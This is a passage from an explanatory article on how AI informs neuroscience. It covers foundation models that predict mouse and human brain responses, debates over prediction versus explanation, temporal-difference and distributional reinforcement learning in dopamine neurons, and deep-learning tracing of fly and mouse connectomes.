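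The striped patches in the second row are a harder test than new videos, because the entire network was trained only on natural videos. Wang and colleagues also used artificial stimuli to test whether the model reproduced a classic finding, that many neurons in visual cortex respond most strongly to edges of a particular orientation. They showed moving noise patterns to three new mice and to the mice's models, then compared each real neuron's preferred orientation with that of its simulated counterpart. The median difference was 4 degrees among the 11% of neurons with the strongest tuning in the model, and 7 degrees with a looser threshold that included 43% of neurons. For neurons that responded strongly to flashing dots at one location, the model predicted that location to within about 2 degrees of the visual field.

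The more surprising results concern anatomy, since the network received no anatomical information. Wang and colleagues treated a neuron's 512 readout weights as a barcode that summarises what the neuron responds to. From the barcode alone, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to 68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It identified which of 11 cell types the neuron was 32% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. Cell types sit at different depths, and the microscope's signal gets noisier with depth, so the classifier might have been using noise to tell them apart. But the barcodes still improved the classification when the researchers also supplied the depth. In a companion study, the barcodes helped predict which neurons connect to each other, beyond what the closeness of their fibres could explain.

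The model also lets researchers keep testing simulated neurons after the animal is dead. The MICrONS team had to slice the mouse's brain to map its wiring, which ruled out further recordings. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports a study that used predictive models this way and found that the area a neuron responds to can have two parts, one where the neuron prefers a fixed pattern and one where the pattern can vary. In one analysis, the researchers cut 10,000 pieces out of natural images for each neuron, placed them in one part while keeping the other unchanged, and had a model predict the responses. Showing a mouse the images for a single neuron would take nearly three hours at one image per second. The researchers also ran closed-loop tests, in which a model chooses images and its predictions are then checked in living animals.

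This is a real gain in speed, and a person can understand and test the result. But the result describes what the neurons respond to without explaining how their circuits produce the response. The model also covers only parts of the visual system in mice passively watching a screen. Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) introduced a larger successor in *OmniMouse* and studied how such models scale, using 150 billion "neural tokens", the small units into which they divided the recordings.

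### Meta's model of the human brain

Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts human fMRI responses to video, sound and language. According to *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, it was trained on about 452 hours of recordings from 25 people and tested on another 695. The headline figure of 720 people therefore overstates how many it was trained on.

TRIBE v2 relies on engineered AI much more than the mouse model does. Three existing networks with fixed weights process the stimulus: Llama 3.2 for text, Wav2Vec-BERT for sound and V-JEPA 2 for video. A transformer then combines 100 seconds of their activity to predict the brain's response once per second at 20,484 points on the cortex's surface and 8,802 locations deeper in the brain. The model has a separate final layer for each person in the training data. In a tenth of the training cases, it instead uses a generic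 final layer, which can later predict the average response of people outside the training data.

The Meta team tested these predictions against the average response of each new group. In the cleanest dataset, the correlation was close to 0.4, twice as high as the correlation between a typical individual's recording and the group average. As in the NeuroAI Turing Test, though, the model only had to do better than a noisy recording of one person. A correlation of 0.4 means that the predictions explain only 16% of the variance in the average response, although some of the remaining variance is noise in the recordings. After fine-tuning on up to an hour of data from a new person, TRIBE v2 predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a linear model trained on that person alone.

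Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the hours of recording per person and had not levelled off at the largest amount tested. Each doubling of the data therefore adds about the same amount of accuracy, so each equal gain requires twice as much new scanning as the last. The four people in this analysis contributed about 67 hours each. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours from roughly 100 people over five years. That is 31 times TRIBE v2's training data, but at 140 hours per person it is only about one more doubling on Meta's curve. The Stanford project may gain more from having more people, a stronger scanner and magnetoencephalography, which tracks brain activity much faster than fMRI.

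The Meta team simulated tests that neuroscientists use to locate specialised brain regions. They showed TRIBE v2 pictures for one second each and compared its predicted responses to different categories. These comparisons identified the known regions for faces, places, bodies and written words. In similar language tests, the model predicted that the language areas would respond more strongly to speech than to other sounds, and that the left side of the brain would be more active for sentences than for lists of words. Its predictions also identified two regions that respond more to stories of emotional pain than to those of physical pain.

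These experiments differ a lot from the films and podcasts used in training, so the results show that the model generalises. But they are not discoveries, because films are full of faces and the recordings already contained the link between seeing a face and activity in the face region. The evidence would be stronger if TRIBE v2 predicted an effect that nobody had reported and a scan then confirmed it.

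The Meta team acknowledges several limits besides the slowness of fMRI. The model treats the brain as a passive observer. To save memory, it also averages video features over the whole frame, which discards information about where things are. The team expects this to harm predictions in early visual areas, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring places. The choice of V-JEPA 2 is another reason for caution. It failed Höfling and colleagues' test of whether a network's layers match particular brain regions, so TRIBE v2 may predict a region well from features that the region doesn't compute.

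### What a prediction leaves out

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, accept that prediction is sometimes enough. A device that adjusts the electrical stimulation of a Parkinson's patient's brain has to forecast what the brain will do, and the patient benefits even if nobody understands the forecast. But they object to treating the forecast as an explanation. Pavlick told the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald, "You can't explain one black box with another black box" (*AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*, 2026). They argue that even a simulation whose activity no test could distinguish from a real person's would meet only a standard of prediction.

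Critics who say an explanation is missing mean at least two things. Zador wants compression, a short description that accounts for many observations. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse with equations in four variables. Sodium rushes into the cell, potassium flows out more slowly, and together these flows produce a spike. A person can run that theory in their head. A foundation model has far too many parameters for that. *Why neural foundation models work* compares the danger to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers produce a useless map as large as the empire it depicts.

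Knowledge of causes is also missing. *Trading places*, published in The Transmitter, argues that to explain a system, researchers have to measure and manipulate its parts and find out which predictions still hold after each intervention. The mouse model can predict how a neuron will respond to a new video, but not what would happen if a drug silenced the inhibitory cells around that neuron, because no part of the network corresponds to those cells.

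A model could meet one of these demands without the other. A faithful simulation of every cell and synapse would predict the drug's effect but be too complicated for anyone to understand, while a simple formula might summarise the responses without identifying their causes. Current foundation models provide neither a causal account nor a simple summary, though researchers can use them to search for both.

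Zador also raises the objection that taxpayers may not mind opaque models if they deliver drugs and ways to suppress seizures, since the public pays for neuroscience largely in the hope of treatments. Zador answers that understanding has practical value because it carries over to new problems. An experiment with simulated planets gives this answer some support.

### A network that predicted orbits

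Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, wanted to know whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind the data. They chose planetary motion because the law is known. In Newton's theory, two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

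You can predict a planet's path without knowing Newton's law. Kepler had already found that planets move in ellipses, and a few past positions are enough to work out a planet's ellipse and where it will go next. But you can't use an ellipse alone to predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine. Newton's law also applies to that case, and to tides and falling apples.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of orbits simulated with Newton's law, and it predicted future positions very accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data to output the force acting on a planet. They call this test an inductive bias probe, and they reason that a network's hidden assumptions affect how it extrapolates from little data. If the transformer had organised its knowledge around gravity, a few examples should have been enough. But the forces it produced made no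 physical sense, and the law that best summarised them changed with the sample of data. Zador concludes that the network had learned a collection of separate rules of thumb that worked for the orbits it was trained on.

Vafa and colleagues ran similar probes with other systems whose rules are known, including the board game Othello. Networks that did better on the probes also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depended on the same rules. This supports Zador's claim that learning the underlying principle is useful in practice.

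In the experiment, the network missed the true law even though the law was simple and the data contained no noise. Researchers therefore have less reason to expect a network trained on noisy recordings of a small part of a brain to discover how the brain works. But the result does not show that prediction can never lead to a law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persisted in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and investigates how inductive biases, a network's built-in preferences for some patterns over others, guide what it learns. If those preferences cause the failure, researchers may be able to change them.

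The mouse model has passed somewhat similar tests. Its predictions carried over from natural videos to dots and noise, although it was still predicting how neurons would respond. The barcodes come closer to the force test, since researchers used them to predict cell types, which the network had never learned to output. These predictions were better than chance but wrong about two times in three. This is evidence that the model captured something real about the cells, but it is a long way from a principle like Newton's.

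### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether much better data would help. They simulated all of the roughly 3,500 transistors in the MOS 6502, the chip in several early home computers. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, and Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons of a brain. They ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulated chip, treated these video games as its behaviour, and applied standard methods from neuroscience.

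One method was to disable the transistors one at a time and see which games still started. Some transistors were essential for only one game. They carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding numbers, that the game happened to depend on, but a similar result in a brain might lead researchers to claim that they had found the *Donkey Kong* cells. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the pixel that the chip had just drawn, much as a neuron's activity varies with the orientation of an edge, although those transistors had no special role in brightness. Other methods detected real features, such as the chip's clock signal, but no method revealed how the chip organises its work, from transistors to logic gates to registers and instructions.

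This study tests methods of analysis rather than prediction, but it matters for foundation models because a perfect digital twin would put neuroscientists in much the same position. They could record and intervene without limit but would still need ideas about what to look for.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to neuroscientists because video games are a poor way to investigate a chip. An engineer would write short programs that differ by a single instruction and compare the results, much as psychologists change one feature of an image at a time. Brains also evolved without the tidy layers that engineers use, so methods that fail on a chip might do better or worse on a brain. The study is strong evidence that complete data and standard methods are not enough, but it doesn't show that better-designed experiments would fail.

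### Whether a model needs a body

On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault. The Transmitter reports that they disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

Brains evolved together with bodies, as The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* stresses. An animal that turns its head changes what it sees, which changes what it does next. A model that maps videos to brain activity leaves out how the animal's actions change what it sees. In principle, a network could learn to make up for the missing body if it had enough data, but *Why neural foundation models work* suggests that the amount would probably be impractical, because the body's effect on the brain varies with attention, engagement, the body's current state and perhaps the animal's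 whole life history.

The mouse model offers a little evidence about how much the body matters. Removing the part that represents running and pupil size reduced the model's accuracy by only 2.8%, and removing the correction for eye position reduced it by 2.3%. But the experiment held the mouse's head in place and played the video regardless of what the mouse did, which limited how much the body could matter.

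Adding a body does not guarantee an explanation either, as Brunton, John Tuthill and two colleagues showed in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a simulation based on the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, to a simulated fly. The worm's neurons received signals from the fly's body, and a separate artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements that imitated a real fly's. The simulated fly walked very realistically, but the result was biologically meaningless because the worm has no legs for its brain to control.

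The trained network between the worm and the legs could evidently make up for a completely wrong brain. The same risk exists wherever researchers connect a model to data through a flexible trained part, such as the linear maps used for brain scores or the readouts of a foundation model. Brunton and colleagues still think virtual animals can be useful, provided that biology determines both the components and the connections between them. Researchers can test a model by swapping in the wrong wiring, and if it performs just as well, its performance is no evidence for the right wiring.

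### Networks as model organisms

The most constructive response to these problems is to follow Toneva and treat the network as a model organism, which researchers can record in full, damage and retrain. For example, her group investigated why language models trained only on written text can predict activity in the parts of auditory cortex that process the basic sounds of speech. They suspected that the reason was word length. Words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, so a model that encodes the number of letters can predict how auditory cortex responds to the number of sounds. When the group found where the model represented word length and disrupted that information, the model could no longer predict activity in auditory cortex. The intervention showed that the model and auditory cortex weren't doing something similar, although a brain score alone would have suggested that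 they were.

Interventions can also produce new hypotheses about brains. Serre and Pavlick describe experiments that add a fixed pattern of activity to a language model. One pattern makes the model respond to "good" with "bad", another makes it respond with the Spanish "bueno", and the same patterns work for other words. If human brains organise concepts in a similar way, simple arithmetic on brain activity should recover relations between meanings. In a bilingual person, for example, the difference between the responses to "good" and "bueno" might resemble the difference between the responses to "cold" and "frío". Researchers can test this with brain recordings, which would be worthwhile even if language models and brains turned out to work differently.

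When a network resembles the brain too little to be a useful model organism, Toneva's group tries to improve it by "brain-tuning". Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, applied this to networks that process spoken language. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. Researchers take a pretrained speech model and fMRI recordings of people listening to stories.
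2. They feed the same stories to the model and add an output layer that predicts the response of each fMRI cube from the model's internal activity.
3. They measure the prediction error and use backpropagation to adjust the speech model itself. Calculating a brain score would adjust only the added layer.
4. They test the tuned model on new brain recordings and on language tasks that involve no brain data.

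After tuning, two of the three families of models predicted new recordings better in the brain regions that process meaning. That is encouraging but not surprising, since the models were trained to predict brain activity. The language tasks provide better evidence, because the tuned models improved at tasks that depend on meaning without losing their basic speech abilities. They had therefore learned something about language from the recordings, not only about fMRI. *Human brain data* reviews a growing number of studies that use brain recordings to improve AI.

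Moussa and colleagues attribute the balance to using recordings from both auditory cortex and the language regions. They expect that recordings from auditory cortex alone would not have improved the models' grasp of meaning, and that recordings from the language regions alone would have damaged the models' handling of speech.

Toneva reports that in later work, brain-tuned models predicted the brain activity of new people listening to new stories, and that these predictions relied on more than word length. The order in which the models' layers process speech also came to match the brain's more closely. Tuning a large model still takes more brain data than a single study usually provides, although *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports progress on this.

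Brain-tuning has so far improved the models more clearly than it has improved our understanding of the brain. Toneva says that the tuned models have begun to process features of speech that researchers have not yet identified. To turn this into a discovery about the brain, researchers would have to identify one of those features, design sounds that vary only that feature, and show that auditory cortex responds to the difference.

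## Ideas and instruments that AI has given neuroscience

Neuroscientists can also use AI without treating any network as a model of the brain. They have borrowed algorithms, which they can test directly on neurons, and software that turns images and video into measurements. Neither use requires them to infer how a brain works from how well a machine performs, so the argument from functional equivalence is much weaker here.

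### The prediction error in dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons are in the midbrain, many of them in the ventral tegmental area, and send their axons to regions involved in motivation and choice, such as the striatum. Researchers had long connected them with reward. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways linked to these cells, often choosing this over food, and cocaine acts partly by prolonging dopamine's effects.

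Recordings from monkeys showed that the cells' firing depends on more than whether a reward arrives. A monkey learned to get a drop of juice by touching a lever when a light came on. At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate just when the juice was due.

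Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained all three responses with temporal-difference (TD) learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced in the early 1980s. A TD learner tries to predict the value V of its present situation, which is the total reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

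V(t) = expected value of [r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

Here r is the reward at each moment and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how steeply the future is discounted. The learner could wait until all the rewards were in and then correct its prediction, but it would have to remember everything that had led up to them. It can learn sooner by comparing each prediction with the next. If its predictions are right, V(t) should on average equal r(t) + γV(t+1). The TD error is the difference between the two:

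δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

The learner raises its prediction when the error is positive and lowers it when the error is negative.

Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1. Before training, every prediction is zero, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light raises the predicted value from 0 to 1. No earlier cue predicts the light, so the error when it comes on is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. These errors match the burst, the missing response and the dip that the electrodes had recorded. The model also made new predictions, for example that when several cues precede a reward, the burst should move to the earliest reliable one.

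This idea began in psychology, and AI made it more useful to neuroscience. Sutton and Barto drew on experiments with animals. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food no longer surprises it. By 1972, psychologists had a formal model in which surprise drives learning. Computer scientists added a way to calculate the surprise from moment to moment, and used the method in 1992 to teach a computer backgammon. Without that addition, the theory would not explain why the burst moves from the juice to the light.

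### Learning the whole distribution of rewards

The TD learner described so far predicts only the average reward, so it treats a guaranteed reward of 5 the same as an even gamble between 0 and 10. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos built game-playing agents that learned the whole range of possible rewards and their probabilities, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning. This can double a deep-learning agent's performance or more, partly because the network learns more useful internal features when it has more to predict.

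One version needs only a small change to TD learning. The agent keeps many predictions V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, and each has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁺δ if δ is positive

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁻δ if δ is zero or negative

For an even gamble between 0 and 10, a prediction V stops drifting when the upward and downward corrections balance. If good and bad surprises count equally, this happens when 10 − V = V, which gives 5, the average. If good surprises count three times as much as bad ones, the balance is 3 × (10 − V) = V, which gives 7.5. The higher prediction makes good surprises smaller and bad ones larger, which offsets their unequal weights.

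| Learner | Weight on good and bad surprises | Prediction for the gamble | Prediction for a certain 5 | Error if the gamble unexpectedly pays 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 to 3 | 2.5 | 5 | +3.5 |
| Balanced | 1 to 1 | 5 | 5 | +1 |
| Optimistic | 3 to 1 | 7.5 | 5 | −1.5 |

The predictions spread out for the gamble and coincide for the certain reward, so together they reflect risk, which the average leaves out. Neuroscientists could test the prediction in the last column. If dopamine neurons work this way, the same reward should make some of them fire more and others fire less.

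In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues looked for this pattern in existing recordings of mouse dopamine neurons from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. In one experiment, six mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. For each of 40 neurons, the team estimated the reversal point, the drop size at which the neuron's response changes from a decrease in firing to an increase. Standard TD learning implies that all the cells have the same reversal point, at the average reward.

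The cells' reversal points ranged from between the two smallest drop sizes to between the two largest. Reversal points calculated from a random half of the trials predicted those from the other half (r = 0.58), which suggests that noise alone did not produce the spread. A 5-microlitre drop made 13 of the 40 cells fire significantly more than usual and 10 fire significantly less. Both kinds appeared in a single mouse.

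In a second experiment, with five other mice, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 cells, 10 had a response to the 50% odour that was significantly closer to their response to the 90% odour, and 9 had one significantly closer to their response to the 10% odour. Chance alone would have produced about three such cells across both groups.

Diversity alone is fairly weak evidence, since cells could differ for many reasons. A more specific prediction is that cells responding more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should also have higher reversal points, as the optimistic learner does in the table, and they did (p < 0.0001). Dabney and colleagues also used the reversal points and slopes to estimate the distribution of rewards the mice had been getting, and the estimate reproduced several of the separate peaks in the true distribution.

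The samples were small. The researchers had also recorded most of the cells in different sessions, so the cells might have differed only because a mouse expected more on some days than on others. To check this, Dabney and colleagues counted how often the mice licked in anticipation. Licking did not correlate with how optimistic the cells were, and the cells also differed in the one case where the researchers had recorded several at once.

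The evidence already existed, and this is the detail that bears most on whether AI can speed up neuroscience. A 2003 study had mentioned apparent differences among dopamine neurons in a footnote, and the drop-size task came from a 2016 paper by Uchida's group, *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*. Researchers usually averaged over cells and treated the variation as measurement error or as a problem for the theory. They had a reason to look at it differently once engineers had found a use for it. Averaging had made sense partly because standard TD learning, the first idea neuroscience took from AI, implies that all the cells carry the same signal, so that idea had helped to hide the variation that the second idea revealed.

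### Later tests of the distributional account

The 2020 analysis left open whether the rest of the brain uses the information. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) examined the striatum, where dopamine is thought to train predictions of reward. Mice learned that some odours meant 4 microlitres of water every time, and others meant 2 or 6 at even odds. The average is the same, and the mice licked equally for both. Each arrangement had two odours, so the researchers could separate a response to risk from a response to a particular smell.

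The researchers recorded 13,997 neurons in 12 mice. The pattern of activity across the population differed between the certain and the risky odours, and a decoder trained to tell one pair apart also performed above chance on the other pair. After the researchers destroyed the dopamine inputs, the information about risk became disorganised while the information about average reward survived. This intervention makes the evidence stronger than the original study's, but the effect was modest. The axis that separated odours by average reward accounted for 73% of the differences in activity between odours, and the axis that separated certain from risky odours accounted for 10%. Fewer individual neurons encoded risk than the researchers' benchmark predicted.

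*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar mixture of optimistic and pessimistic cells in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. It also tested learning directly and found that neurons differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and from bad surprises. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025) extends the idea to time. In recordings that included 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice, some cells discounted delayed rewards more steeply than others, so the population carried information about when a reward might come as well as how large it might be. Margarida Sousa, the first author, says in the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) that the project began with a talk by Matthew Botvinick of the AI company DeepMind, one of Dabney's co-authors.

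The matter is still unsettled. Lowet and colleagues note that other researchers have explained the 2020 data differently, and that some doubt the brain encodes reward probabilities at all.

### Challenges to the dopamine theory

Recordings from mice have challenged the underlying theory that dopamine neurons signal a prediction error. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes how Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, assumed the theory would explain recordings from mice navigating a virtual maze. Instead, some dopamine neurons responded to what the mice saw, and others to movement or to the demands of the task. Daw and his colleagues have since proposed that each neuron computes a prediction error from a limited set of inputs, which would preserve the theory for the population as a whole.

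Other groups want to replace TD learning. In 2022, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that learning works backwards, in a model called "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", or ANCCR. In TD learning, a cue leads the animal to predict what comes next, whereas in ANCCR, a meaningful event such as a reward triggers a search through memory for what came before it. In this model, dopamine signals that an event is worth such a search. One advantage is that the animal doesn't have to track the time since every cue that might matter, which the original TD model requires. The two theories also make different predictions about repeated, unannounced drops of sugar water. Classic TD learning implies that the dopamine response should shrink as the animal gets used to them, but Namboodiri's group found that it grew. They reported that ANCCR did better in all 11 of their experiments.

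Joe Paton, whose laboratory took part in the 2025 work on timing, replied that other versions of the prediction-error model can explain most of those results. Namboodiri thinks this flexibility is a weakness, because a theory that researchers adjust for each experiment could fit any result. His objection is reasonable, but it would be stronger if a single version of ANCCR had also explained the decades of earlier findings that the TD model covers.

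A result about learning speed is more awkward for TD learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone, with 60 seconds between trials for one group and 600 for the other. The 60-second group needed 94 trials on average before they licked in response to the tone, and the 600-second group needed 8.8. The total training time was about the same, so the 60-second group had apparently learned nothing extra from nine out of every ten trials. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials in the 600-second group, 3.6 instead of 36. A second pair of groups, with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, showed the same tenfold difference.

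In TD learning, the modeller is free to choose the learning rate, which affects how much is learned from each trial. A modeller could therefore reproduce the result by setting the rate in proportion to the time between rewards, but Burke and colleagues show that ANCCR provides a reason for doing so, which TD theory lacks. Their experiment is good evidence that standard TD learning does not fully explain how fast animals learn. It is weaker evidence on whether a dopamine burst represents a TD error once learning is under way.

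Answers to that second question have been encouraging for the older theory. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that Uchida's group used light to activate D1 neurons in the mouse striatum, whose activity grows as an animal learns to expect a reward. The dopamine neurons responded with a burst and then a delayed suppression. This resembles subtracting a delayed copy of a signal from the signal itself, which measures how much the signal has just changed and gives the γV(t+1) − V(t) part of the TD error. The relative strength of the burst and the suppression could set γ. The circuit behaved the same way in untrained mice, so it seems to compute the difference before the animal has learned anything. Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, found that signals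 for the value of each choice formed in the striatum even when the only reward was artificial stimulation of dopamine neurons.

Namboodiri told Mesa that the circuit result does not rule out ANCCR, which also involves comparing present and previous values. Qian and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between the theories. They found that extra rewards weakened a learned association more when they came without warning than when another cue announced them, which favours predictions that run forward in time. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues in response that a mouse might treat the two cues as interchangeable, so that an announced reward would partly protect the old association.

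Present evidence suggests that TD learning is a good first approximation of what many dopamine neurons do in simple tasks, but an incomplete account of how animals learn. Even so, this algorithm written for machines has been very useful to neuroscientists. For nearly three decades it has given them clear predictions to test, and some of those tests have revealed its faults.

### Tracing neurons through electron-microscope images

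The other kind of help is software, and the largest success of that software so far is probably the connectome. The thinnest branches of a neuron are less than a tenth of a micrometre wide, too fine for an ordinary light microscope to separate in packed tissue. Researchers therefore cut or mill the tissue into layers at most a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and stack the pictures into a three-dimensional image. In any one picture, a neuron appears as a scatter of small outlines among thousands of others, and researchers have to work out which outlines belong to the same cell. People did this by eye for the roundworm *C. elegans*, and took more than a decade to trace about 300 neurons.

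Deep learning suits the problem because people can colour in the cells in images of small blocks of tissue, and a network can learn to reproduce the colouring. In the approach behind the main fly and mouse connectomes, a convolutional network estimates whether each pair of neighbouring voxels (three-dimensional pixels) belongs to the same cell. Other software then joins the voxels most likely to belong together into fragments, and the fragments into neurons.

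In 2018, Google researchers led by Michał Januszewski introduced an alternative, the flood-filling network, which grows one cell at a time. The network receives a small cube of the image around a point inside the cell, along with its current estimate of which voxels belong to the cell, and improves that estimate. The cube then moves to wherever the estimated cell runs off its edge, and the network repeats this until it finds no more of the cell to fill. In songbird brain tissue, the method followed 1.1 millimetres of wiring on average before making an error.

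Neurons are long, so even at that rate, one with five centimetres of branches would contain about 45 errors. Some are splits, where the software loses a branch at a thin or badly imaged spot. Others are mergers, where it fuses two cells and so assigns one cell's connections to the other. Proofreaders look for shapes that no real neuron has, such as a branch that ends abruptly or a cell with two nuclei, and go back to the original images to correct the errors.

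The FlyWire consortium published a map of the adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. Neural networks traced the neurons, and scientists and volunteers spent an estimated 33 person-years proofreading the result. Tracing the whole brain by hand would not have been feasible. Other networks located the synapses, and Nils Eckstein and colleagues trained one to use images of a neuron's synapses to identify which neurotransmitter the neuron releases. People struggle to do this from the same images, but the network was right for 94% of neurons. The transmitter usually indicates whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

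A mouse's brain is much harder to map. The MICrONS project, which also supplied recordings for the foundation model of mouse visual cortex, imaged about a cubic millimetre, or a five-hundredth of the brain. That volume contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Researchers have thoroughly checked the axons of only a small share of the neurons, so studies of which neurons connect to which are often limited to those. Even so, the project has shown that inhibitory cells connect selectively to particular cell types, to a degree that earlier methods could not establish.

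The software was also only one part of the effort. The Transmitter's *AI can't solve the brain without data that fit together* points out that the MICrONS dataset took half a decade to build, and that the teams planned from the start how to match the recordings to the anatomy. Elsewhere in neuroscience, laboratories often leave out details of their methods that affect their measurements, and a better network would not recover that missing information. For example, correcting for a small voltage at the tip of the recording pipette can shift a measurement by 10 to 15 millivolts. Shreejoy Tripathy and colleagues found that accounting for such differences in method raised the accuracy of a neuron-type classifier from 48% to 81%.

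A connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons, changes what researchers can ask because it includes connections that nobody was looking for. By contrast, Santiago Ramón y Cajal's drawings of neurons from the turn of the twentieth century showed the connections that fitted the pathway he had in mind. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the wiring of the fly's visual system to predict that six little-understood cell types detect the local orientation of what the fly sees. Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024), in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, similarly used anatomy to predict which visual features flies use to navigate.

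Researchers also use deep learning to measure behaviour. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Start Loving NeuroAI*, Pereira argues that it has turned movement, which was long hard to quantify, into data as rich as neural recordings. In 2023 Sandeep Robert Datta's group used machine learning to divide a mouse's spontaneous movement into brief recurring units and found that dopamine in the striatum fluctuates with them, even though the mouse receives no reward. This finding is some of the evidence that complicates the theory of dopamine that came from AI.

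Zador's complaint about prediction without understanding mostly doesn't apply to tracing and tracking software. Researchers don't need to understand how a network traced an axon, because they can check the result against the image. The insight has to come afterwards, from people or from a different kind of model.

### A network with the wiring of a fly

A wiring diagram does not specify how strong each synapse is or how quickly each neuron responds, and circuits with identical wiring can behave differently. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* argues that researchers will have to stimulate neurons and measure the consequences to find out how activity spreads. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead fixed the wiring of an artificial network to match the fly's and used deep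 learning to estimate the missing synapse strengths and response speeds.

Their model covers the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. In simplified form, the voltage v of each neuron changes according to

τ dv/dt = −v + v₀ + Σ (sign × s × N × max(0, v′)) + light input

The sum runs over all the neurons that connect to this one, and v′ is the voltage of each. N, the number of synapses, comes from the connectome, and the sign comes largely from data on which genes the cells express. Training only has to find the time constant τ and resting voltage v₀ of each cell type, and the strength s of a single synapse between each pair of types. Because the fly's eye repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, all cells of a type can share these values. That leaves 734 unknowns, compared with well over a million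 in a model without the connectome.

Lappalainen and colleagues found the 734 values by showing the network clips from an animated film and training it with backpropagation to estimate how each part of the scene was moving. A second, ordinary network converted the simulated neurons' activity into the estimate. It received only the activity at the present instant, so it had to rely on the simulated neurons to detect motion. The training used no recordings of neural activity.

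The researchers trained 50 such models from different starting points and compared the ten best at the task with measurements from 26 published studies. These were the main results:

- Some fly neurons respond mainly to light getting brighter and others to it getting darker. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the middle value across the models was right for all 32. The single best model was right for 30.
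- The cells called T4 and T5 are the first in the fly's visual system to respond selectively to the direction of motion, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones. The models reproduced this, and also predicted correctly that the cells feeding into them are not selective.
- The simulated T4 cells worked by a mechanism that experiments support. Excitation arrives quickly, inhibition arrives late and from a neighbouring point, and so the two cancel more for motion in one direction than in the other.
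- The best group of models got the response of one major input cell, Tm4, the wrong way round.

The first result owes little to deep learning. When the team kept the wiring but gave the 734 unknowns random values, the network still accurately predicted the preferences for brighter or darker. Knowing which connections excite and which inhibit was enough. With random values, however, the network predicted direction preferences poorly. So did networks that were trained on the task but given only which types of cell connect, without the detailed wiring between individual cells. The predictions about motion therefore needed both the connectome and the training. These comparisons show that the model does worse with less accurate wiring, a kind of control that was missing when a worm's brain appeared to make a fly walk.

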